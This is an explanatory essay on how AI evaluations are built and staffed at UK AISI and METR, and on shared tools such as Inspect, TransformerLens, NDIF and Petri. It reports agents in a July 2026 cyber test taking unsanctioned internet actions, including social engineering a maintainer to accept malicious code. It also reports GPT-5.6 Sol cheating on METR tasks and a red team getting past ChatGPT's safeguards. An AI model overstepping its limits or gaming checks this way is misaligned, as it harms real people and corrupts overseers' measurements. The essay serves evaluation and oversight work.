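The British government set up the institute (AISI) in November 2023. In June 2026, AISI's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff, separate policy, operations and strategy teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. NewsTimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile, puts the whole staff at roughly 100, which looks too low unless it leaves out the non-technical teams. The equivalent US agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget.

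AISI divides much of its research by type of risk, such as cyber attacks, other crime, autonomous systems that escape human control, and manipulation of people. The teams working on these risks need experts in the field where the harm would occur, as well as people who know AI. AISI's job advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* describes a team of cybersecurity researchers, machine learning researchers, research engineers and infrastructure engineers. The cybersecurity researcher helps design the research strategy and the threat model (an account of who might attack what, and how), then works with the engineers to build challenges.

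The lead's job is therefore often split between a security specialist, who knows what a realistic attack looks like, and a machine learning researcher, who knows whether the model had a fair chance to show what it can do. According to another advertisement, research scientists in AISI's Misuse Red Team lead on direction and research engineers lead on execution. That is a clearer division than Anthropic's interpretability team had in 2024.

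In AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the Autonomous Systems team explains how it turns a broad question into work for engineers. The team starts with a dangerous capability, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet, and draws a diagram that breaks it into smaller capabilities. It then builds tests for these, often with simulated websites and networks. There are 50 tasks for self-replication. Once the diagram exists, several engineers can work on different tasks at the same time, but nobody will build a test for a capability that the experts left out of it.

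### An evaluation built with Inspect

AISI released *Inspect* in May 2024. Its documentation describes ready-made components that users can combine or replace. In an invented example, users could combine them to test whether an AI agent can investigate a break-in. The agent gets a company's login records and has to name the account that the intruder used.

1. The dataset is a table of test cases. Each row has an input (the question the agent receives) and a target (the name of the right account). Suppose there are 30 cases.
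2. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. The simplest one sends the question to the model and takes its reply. For this test, the team would use Inspect's built-in agent, which lets the model reason, use a tool such as a command line, look at the result and repeat until it submits an answer.
3. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, so that they cannot damage the rest of the computer. Here it holds the login records.
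4. The scorer compares the answer with the target. One built-in scorer accepts any answer that contains the target text.
5. The log stores the model's messages, its use of tools and its score, so a researcher can later find out why it failed.

To test another model, the team changes the model's name and runs everything again. A new engineer can write much of this alone, but each part involves choices that need more knowledge.

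| Part | A new engineer can | An expert has to |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Load and format the cases | Write realistic records and settle the right answers |
| Solver | Connect the agent and its tools | Decide which tools and limits give the model a fair chance |
| Sandbox | Set it up from a standard template | Judge whether it resembles a real company's system |
| Scorer | Match answers to targets | Decide which answers should count |
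| Log | Search it for crashes | Recognize behaviour that the score does not capture |

If the intruder's login is the only one from abroad, the test is too easy. A security expert would add logins from an employee on a business trip and a colleague who works at night, and would know which details still identify the intruder. An engineer without that experience might produce 30 cases that run without errors but measure very little.

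Copying a standard setup can also produce misleading scores, even when the code has no bugs, because the settings may not suit the new test. In AISI's own example of a hacking exercise, the agent has three attempts to find a hidden string and passes if its answer contains the string. Extra attempts do little harm there, because a model is very unlikely to guess the string. In the break-in test, suppose the agent can narrow the search to five suspicious accounts but no further. With one attempt, it would guess right 20% of the time, or in 6 of the 30 cases. With three attempts, it would guess right 60% of the time, or in 18 cases. It could even pass every time by listing all five names in one answer.

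### The public collection and its rules

AISI also started Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that anyone can run, because many organizations were separately writing the same tests with little review of each other's work. The non-profit Arcadia Impact runs the collection. *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's appeal for $50,000 to keep it going, lists AISI, the evaluation group METR, the research organization RAND and the US government's testing centre CAISI among the collection's users.

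Volunteers wrote part of the collection. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one technical project manager oversees 5 to 10 engineers. A group of 10 is nearly twice the size of FAR.AI's planned research groups.

The work makes this ratio easier to manage. Volunteers mostly adapt evaluations that researchers have already published, so someone else has chosen the question and designed the test. Managers can also check a volunteer's version against the published scores. If a paper reports 62% for a model, a result of 61% gives the manager some reason to trust the new version, while 35% means something has probably gone wrong. The manager doesn't need to be an expert in what the evaluation measures to make this comparison, but the comparison won't reveal a fault in the original evaluation.

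By 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, containing over 200 tasks, and central review could not keep up. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes two conflicts. Evaluations need fixed versions of other software to give the same results each year, but those versions clash when 120 evaluations share one package. Users also want reliable tests, but thoroughly checking every submission discourages contributors.

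On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals therefore stopped accepting code for new evaluations and became a register. Authors now keep their code in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. There are four requirements:

- The evaluation uses Inspect.
- It marks its tasks in the standard way.
- It includes a standard configuration file.
- It fixes the versions of any outside files it needs.

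All four concern whether the software will run, not whether the evaluation measures what its author claims. Inspect Evals lists each entry at a fixed version of its code, which stops a test from changing without notice. Most of the other quality checks inform users but don't block a submission. An AI agent does some of the checks on changes to the collection itself. The maintainers may add minimum standards later.

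The register saves the maintainers' time but may take up more of users' time than it saves. Suppose a careful review takes 10 hours and 50 teams want to use an evaluation. If each team does its own 2-hour check instead of relying on one review by the maintainers, the teams spend 100 hours in total and the evaluation still hasn't been carefully reviewed.

With the release of *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the maintainers also stopped accepting changes to existing evaluations from anyone they had not already approved. Others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. A good log means a maintainer doesn't have to reproduce the problem first.

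AISI has also offered bounties to outside contributors for new tasks. For evaluations of autonomous systems, AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires submissions to use Inspect and follow a template, so staff can run them all in the same way. As with red-teaming bounties, someone still has to judge each submission. For these tasks, the judge has to be a domain expert who can tell whether the task measures a dangerous capability.

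### Other organizations on the same software

More than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by June 2026, according to AISI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. These endorsements come from AISI's own announcement, but Apollo's decision is better evidence than praise alone because replacing working software takes a lot of work.

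A shared format also makes it easier for people to move between organizations. An engineer who learned Inspect at Apollo can read an AISI evaluation on the first day, but may not know why AISI chose those cases. In June 2026, AISI published guidance on the systems around Inspect, including ways to isolate risky tests and control access to models.

### A network with 32 steps

AISI's most demanding cyber tests use ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack over many steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one range in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10. Specialists had to design the attack route only once, so AISI could test the newer version within about a month and compare the two results directly.

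With only ten attempts per version, the result is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would still get six or more about 18% of the time. The result does show that both versions could finish.

A long range also turns small improvements into large ones. Suppose every step is equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt:

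chance of completing the range = (chance of completing one step)³²

A completion rate of 30% then requires 96.3% success on each step, and a rate of 60% requires 98.4%, so a gain of 2.1 percentage points per step doubles the completion rate. It therefore helps to record how far each attempt got as well as whether it finished. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a step or find another route.

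It is less clear how many people this took. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, lists building ranges and testing Mythos Preview as examples of the team's daily work but does not give the team's size. The results show that a completed range is quick to reuse, but they don't show how many engineers each lead directed to build it.

### The July 2026 incident

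In late July 2026, AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

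| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

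The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of the sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. An engineer who reuses an approved setup has little reason to question such a decision, so someone senior has to review it.

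The task instructions also contained a mistake, which in a number of runs led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme solutions. But this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents acted this way even when they had the information they needed. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping), because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

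AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now giving its ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, and will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans to have METR review the incident.

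Other evaluators had related problems. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Models from Meta and Google reached outside companies in tests run by the contractor Irregular. A contractor that tests models for several developers can expose all of them to the same faulty setup.

### The same error everywhere

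None of the causes AISI lists is a fault in Inspect itself. The incident still shows a risk of shared setups, because one decision about internet access applied to all 122 runs. If the decision had applied to only one run, any damage would have been limited to that run.

The same reasoning applies to errors that only distort a score. Suppose 20 organizations need a scorer, and each scorer has a 5% chance of containing a serious error.

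| | Each writes its own | All share one |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of organizations with the error | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one has it | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 have it | Practically zero | 5% |

Sharing evaluation software removes one way of noticing a faulty scorer, although it doesn't increase the average number of organizations affected. When one organization in 20 has a faulty scorer, its results differ from the others' and someone may ask why. A fault shared by all 20 produces results that agree, which a government may mistake for independent confirmation.

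A shared scorer should contain fewer errors, because more people use it and report faults. If that lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 1%, the average number of affected organizations falls from 1 to 0.2. One correction reaches everyone who updates. If the fault was only in the scorer, they can use the logs to rescore old answers without rerunning the model. Sharing is therefore probably worthwhile for the routine parts. If a release decision depends on a result, it would be sensible to have a second team write its own scorer and choose its own settings without looking at the first team's version.

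### What standard tests leave out

One possible objection to good shared software is that evaluators will mostly measure what fits it, such as questions with short answers that a program can check. AISI concedes part of this in its research agenda. It had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by then, but wrote that such tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so they do not represent what a skilled attacker would get out of it. AISI's early tests of AI help with crime used only text and a single exchange, whereas a real criminal could ask follow-up questions.

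AISI uses the automated tests as a quick first measurement, then has experts in security and AI work with the model directly. They look for the hardest things it can do and the least human help it needs. Red-teamers also work in a more open-ended way. NewsTimes reports that a team led by Xander Davies took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips. If the team had tried only a fixed list of known attacks, it might have concluded that the safeguards held.

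This answer is convincing only if the experts have time for such work. Suppose running and scoring each of the 80 tests by hand would take an expert one hour. Automation would then free 80 hours for every new model, or two weeks of one person's time. If managers use that time to test more models instead, the institute will produce more scores without learning more about the upper limit. AISI also hopes to rely less on experts by training models to perform better on cyber tasks before it tests them.

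In the July runs, the score recorded only whether an agent had solved the challenge. AISI's staff had to search the transcripts automatically and have experts read them to establish that an agent had tried to deceive a software maintainer along the way.

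## METR's time-horizon measurements and the people who make them

AISI uses experts to design its tests and to judge what a score leaves out. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, also needs skilled people to take the tests, because it measures AI models against the time a person would need for the same task. It summarizes each model's results as a single number, the time horizon. The first paper on the measure has 26 authors, including Daniel Ziegler and Seraphina Nix, who worked on Redwood's injury classifier. Paid outsiders also did much of the work.

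### How the measure works

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit the results with a logistic curve, which can be written as:

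chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1:

| Human time for the task | t / h | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |

The model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. In practice, METR works in reverse, observing how often a model succeeds and then finding the h and β that fit best.

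The measured time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people as well as on the model's performance. Suppose the 8-hour tasks in the example really take people only 4 hours. If the model made the same number of attempts at each length, the best-fitting horizon drops from 2 hours to about 1 hour 40 minutes, even though the model's results on the tasks are unchanged.

| Step | Who does it | Amount of work |
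|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | Staff and paid outsiders | 170 tasks in 2025, 228 in January 2026 |
| Timing people | Contractors, and staff for the shortest tasks | Over 800 attempts in the 2025 paper |
| Running a model | Staff | About 1,000 runs per model |
| Reviewing transcripts | Software and people flag runs, and several reviewers decide | The flagged runs |
| Fitting the curve | Researchers | One fit per model, repeated many times to estimate the uncertainty |

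### Writing and checking tasks

The 170 tasks came from three sets. The shortest 66, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, take a person up to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine learning projects with a fixed length of 8 hours. Each task needs instructions, any starting files, and a program that scores the result.

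METR has paid outsiders to write some of these tasks. *Bounty*, one of its calls for submissions, asked for tasks that would take a professional at least 6 hours, and in some cases more than 20. *Task Development Engineer*, a later METR advertisement, sought contractors to write tasks, check other people's tasks, and supply human completion times.

An outside contributor describes the arrangement in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contributor had to recruit and manage a playtester, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. Nobody completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so METR based its estimate of how long the task takes mainly on those reported hours. The contributor says both of them were honest but remained uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version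 at 10. Leaving the testing to the contributor saved METR some supervision but gave it less control over an estimate used in its results.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it changed 53 others. It generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or models could easily cheat on them. The new tasks came from an existing collection and had since passed METR's quality checks, which suggests that checking tasks had delayed the suite's expansion more than writing them had.

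### Paying people for their time

METR calls a timed human attempt at a task a baseline. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors made 558 on the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of which succeeded. METR's own employees made 249 on the shortest tasks, for which ordinary timing would have been too imprecise. The contractors had about five years' experience on average and worked in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR's website lists its current staff by name, but I found no first-hand count of them or of the contractors.

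Contractors received bonuses for succeeding and for being fastest. As with Redwood's contractors, the pay affected how they worked. Someone stuck on a task could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another. METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task, but Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' own time horizon with the same formula and got about 1.5 hours, which they considered artificially low.

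METR counts only successful attempts when it sets a task's length, partly because many contractors failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom. This can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. The outside contributor gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100. If attempts stop at around 8 hours, the successful times for both will look similar.

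METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement from around the start of 2025, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses. A 16-hour baseline at those rates would cost the following, if other contractors also averaged 16 hours:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| 16 hours at $100 | $1,600 |
| Bonus for success, at $50 an hour | $800 |
| Bonus for the fastest success, at $100 an hour | $1,600 |
| Total for the fastest successful contractor | $4,000 |

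About half of the contractors' attempts failed, and METR paid for those hours too. If each success comes with one failed 16-hour attempt, an ordinary success costs $1,600 + $2,400 = $4,000. Three successes for one task, including the fastest contractor's extra bonus, would cost $13,600. This estimate is probably too low, because people fail more often on longer tasks and because it omits the time staff spend recruiting contractors and checking recordings. One of the paper's authors told the contributor in a written reply that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines.

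### More long tasks, fewer measured times

| | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks but did not measure human times for any more of them. The 26 long tasks without measured times have estimates instead. If each took 16 hours, three successful baselines per task would cost about $354,000 in total.

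Measured times would be much more accurate than estimates. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single baseline. Based on METR's noise figures, averaging three successful baselines would reduce the factor to about 1.8.

The estimates do not seem to have distorted the trend in the first paper, since the outside contributor reran the analysis without them and got almost the same result. One of the paper's lead authors explained in a note published by METR (2026) that the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so misjudging some of them by a factor of two or three hardly affects the doubling time. The team had deliberately done only enough work to get a sufficiently robust result, because tasks and baselines were so expensive. However, a colleague, Tom Cunningham,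 pointed out that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it consistently overestimates or underestimates the length of the long tasks.

That risk grows as models improve, because the long tasks then determine the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR said it was investing heavily in hiring.

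### Running models and judging their work

To measure a new model, METR's staff first try it on a small separate set of tasks and choose the software that gives it tools. They then launch six runs per task. The runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repairs, and people have to check the runs for cheating afterwards, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

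METR used to run its evaluations on Vivaria, which it built in 2023. In January 2026 it announced a move to Inspect, AISI's shared software, giving little explanation beyond calling Inspect widely adopted and open-source. METR compared five models on both systems to check whether the move changed its results. Two did significantly better on Vivaria, but METR judged the effect on its estimates to be small compared with the effect of changing the tasks.

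Even with shared software, METR could measure only a limited number of models. In early September 2026 it still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it said its capacity was limited. It has advertised some of the measurement steps as separate jobs, including a "Human Data Lead" and, more recently, a role running evaluations.

METR could hire contractors to review more work, but an experiment by Kwa and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They took a handful of real problems from METR's own code and had both contractors and the code's maintainers grade solutions.

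| | Maintainers | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grade one solution | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Correlation between different people's grades | 88–91% | 50–60% |

Contractors were also 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers at fixing the problems. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Contractors lacked the maintainers' shared context and first had to work out how the code was organized. The experiment was small, but it suggests that adding contractors works better for timing self-contained tasks than for judging work that depends on knowing the project.

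### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

METR normally scores cheating as failure. An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which two succeed honestly, four fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 60% if it counts them as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the differences were much larger:

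| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not stated in METR's summary |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model for finding the answer. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

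More reviewers could find more of the cheating, but they could not tell what the model would have done without the loophole. Engineers could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, which would take longer but might give a clearer answer. Instead, METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

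### A mistake in the curve

Until March 2026, METR's fitting software included a penalty on large β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the software overstated their horizons. Fixing the mistake reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

The researcher who explained the fix also tested other reasonable choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

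| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the fix | About 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model more successes lowers its horizon because of how the software fits the curve. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the software fits a shallower curve to allow for those failures, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at shorter tasks. The last row is especially uncertain because the size of the errors in the human times is itself an estimate.

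A researcher working alone tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Most of the results stayed within METR's published margins of error, which were often a factor of two in each direction. The researcher concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. None of the alternative fits could make up for the shortage of long tasks.

The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time humans need for them grows. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

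### What contractors and programs can handle

METR can hire strangers to time its tasks because the tasks are self-contained, and it can run thousands of attempts because a program scores them. Critics object that these features also make the tasks unlike most real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, which show that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. Witkin also criticizes METR in *Against the METR graph* for relying on a small, biased sample of people.

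Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. That was a reasonable defence of the trend in 2025, though all of those tasks had automatic scoring. Naam's figures are a stronger challenge to the trend because they come from actual work, but they cover only a few months at one company.

METR has since tried a measure that does not need new baselines. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared AI agents with volunteers who had spent two years making a small language model train faster. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed. The comparison took far less labour than hundreds of timed attempts, but METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain,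 and few research problems have such a detailed public record.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), also a second-hand source, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. At the 2025 rates, one successful 40-hour baseline would cost $6,000 to $10,000, excluding failed attempts.

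The open-ended tasks also take time from METR's own researchers. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the results by hand and considered none of them useful.

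## Shared tools and platform teams

METR left much of the upkeep of its evaluation software to engineers at another organization when it moved to Inspect. A platform team builds and maintains tools for many research groups at once and does not run research projects of its own. It does work once that every project would otherwise have to repeat. Whether this saves time overall depends on how many projects use the tools and for how long.

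### When a shared tool pays for itself

The saving in hours is:

net saving = (projects × hours saved per project) − hours to build − (years × upkeep per year)

Suppose engineers spend 1,000 hours building a tool and 500 hours a year maintaining it, and it saves each project 60 hours. With 20 projects a year, it saves 1,200 hours a year, or 700 after maintenance. The tool makes up for the 1,000 hours spent building it in about 17 months, if researchers still want it by then.

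| What happens over two years | Hours saved | Hours spent | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 projects use it each year | 2,400 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Research changes direction after a year, and the team drops the tool | 1,200 | 1,500 | −300 |
| Research changes direction, but 5 projects still use it in the second year | 1,500 | 2,000 | −500 |
| Only one group uses it, for 4 projects a year | 480 | 2,000 | −1,520 |

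In the third case, the tool saves five projects 300 hours but takes 500 hours to maintain, so the team would save time by dropping it. The people on those projects will probably still ask to keep it, because someone else does the maintenance.

The formula treats all hours as equal. If a tool saves a research lead's time and takes the time of engineers who are easier to hire, it can be worth building even if it takes more hours than it saves. In the second case, the tool would break even if an hour saved were worth 1.25 hours spent. Anthropic's interpretability team reduces the risk of a net loss of hours by waiting until an idea has shown some success before building much for it.

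### Reading and changing a model's internals

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, a library for studying what happens inside a language model. According to an older description on Ecosyste.ms, its core features were inspired by Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic. TransformerLens places hooks at fixed points in a model. When the computation reaches a hook, the hook runs a function the researcher wrote, which can save or overwrite the activations. Without the library, the researcher first has to find the right place in each model's code.

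NNsight, from Northeastern University, does a similar job. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B continues the phrase "The truth is the". When the researcher sets three neurons in one layer to 10, the model reverses its meaning, producing "lie", for instance, instead of "truth". This change takes six lines of code with standard tools and three with NNsight. That saves a researcher a few minutes on one experiment, and more time if they want to repeat it on many models or on a model too big for one computer.

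Supporting many models was the hardest part of maintaining TransformerLens. Its maintainers used to rewrite every type of model in one common form, so that analysis code written for one model worked on all of them. But each new type took a lot of work, and any difference between the rewrite and the original could cause errors. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), support fell behind the models people wanted to study. The new version wraps each model's original code in an adapter that gives its parts standard names. It supports 48 architectures, which together cover about 9,000 models. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families.

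The change also affects existing research. The old version rearranged a model's weights by default when loading it, but the new one doesn't. Researchers who depend on the rearranged weights have to turn on a compatibility mode, and if they forget, they may get different activations from the same model.

TransformerLens has had one primary maintainer at a time. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, took over part-time in April 2024. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that in his first month he merged about 30 contributions from around 20 people, many of whom had waited a long time for a reply. Jonah Larson, who had worked with him elsewhere, replaced him in February 2026. A commenter on the funding site Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that rely on the library, including some from METR, Apollo Research and Redwood. This count is good evidence of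 use, but it does not separate active research from old projects and exercises.

### Running experiments on someone else's computers

Getting a very large model to run can take more engineering than the experiment itself. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each, so a group has to divide the model among at least 11 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this for researchers. The US National Science Foundation granted $9 million for it, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. An experiment works as follows:

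1. The researcher writes code with NNsight on a laptop. NNsight records the operations without running them.
2. It turns them into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and the points where each reads from the model or changes it, and sends this to NDIF.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded. It carries out the operations while the model runs.
4. The laptop receives only the results that the researcher asked to save.

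The researcher can switch from a local run to a remote one by adding a single setting. The graph is also a complete record of the changes to the model, so another group can rerun them without rebuilding the first group's system.

Several people can safely share one copy of a model because an experiment cannot permanently change it. Anthropic's Garcon is more flexible because it lets researchers run any code they like, but each user needs a separate copy. Ten users of Llama 3.1 405B would need 110 processors for separate copies. Sharing one copy would take 11, although users might have to wait for each other.

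Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment on models with up to 66 billion weights. On a group's own computer, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while on NDIF it was negligible. Remote access added a roughly constant delay to the experiment itself. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more, so researchers who use smaller ones have little reason to switch.

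They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers to find out whether researchers were avoiding large models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. More capable open models were available for part of that time, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering was one obstacle. But some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, as Greenblatt did at Redwood, and remote access would not change that choice.

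By April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers at leading conferences and elsewhere, though some may have used only NNsight on local computers, because NDIF asks users of either tool to report their work. NDIF also employs someone to run workshops, since researchers have to learn the tool before it can save them time. NDIF cannot give people outside Anthropic or OpenAI access to the internals of Claude or GPT models. The companies would have to set up a similar service themselves, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider technically feasible.

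### A public browser of features

Anthropic needed an engineering project to find examples of what millions of features in its own models respond to. Neuronpedia is a website that offers the results of such work for open models. A researcher can type in a sentence, find the features that are most active on it, and open a page with other texts that activate them. The site can also strengthen a feature while the model writes, so the researcher can quickly test a guess about what the feature does. Neuronpedia has more than 50 million searchable features and other directions, including those from Gemma Scope.

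Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. At first he tried to crowdsource explanations through a game with leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. But Lin writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that the game served only one part of one research question. He dropped it in early 2024 to support researchers more broadly.

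Neuronpedia has since stayed in use through several changes in research fashion. The first posts in its *The Residual Stream*, from March 2025, are mostly about sparse autoencoders. Circuit tracing followed in June, and in 2026 the site added Anthropic's method for translating activations into text. Engineers can usually adapt a search page or a database to a new kind of direction, so a change in research focus makes only part of their work obsolete. Suppose 600 of the original 1,000 hours in the break-even calculation went into parts that the team can reuse. A new tool of about the same size would then take 400 hours instead of 1,000.

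### Automated audits of behaviour

Anthropic's Petri and Bloom reduce the engineering needed to test how a model behaves. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as one where an office assistant comes across evidence of fraud. A language model called the auditor then talks to the model being tested, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools that model tries to use. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

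Bloom, which followed in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour, generates and runs many situations that might elicit it, and estimates how often the behaviour occurs. Petri is therefore more useful for finding unexpected problems, and Bloom for measuring a known one.

Before such tools, an engineer might have had to build a simulated inbox and a set of company files for each situation. If each took 8 hours, 100 situations would take 800 hours, whereas writing 100 descriptions at 10 minutes each takes about 17 hours. The researcher still has to check the results. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge flags nine of these along with 5% of the harmless ones. Reading the roughly 59 flagged conversations at 10 minutes each takes about 10 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000, but the researcher misses the one deceptive conversation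 that the judge didn't flag.

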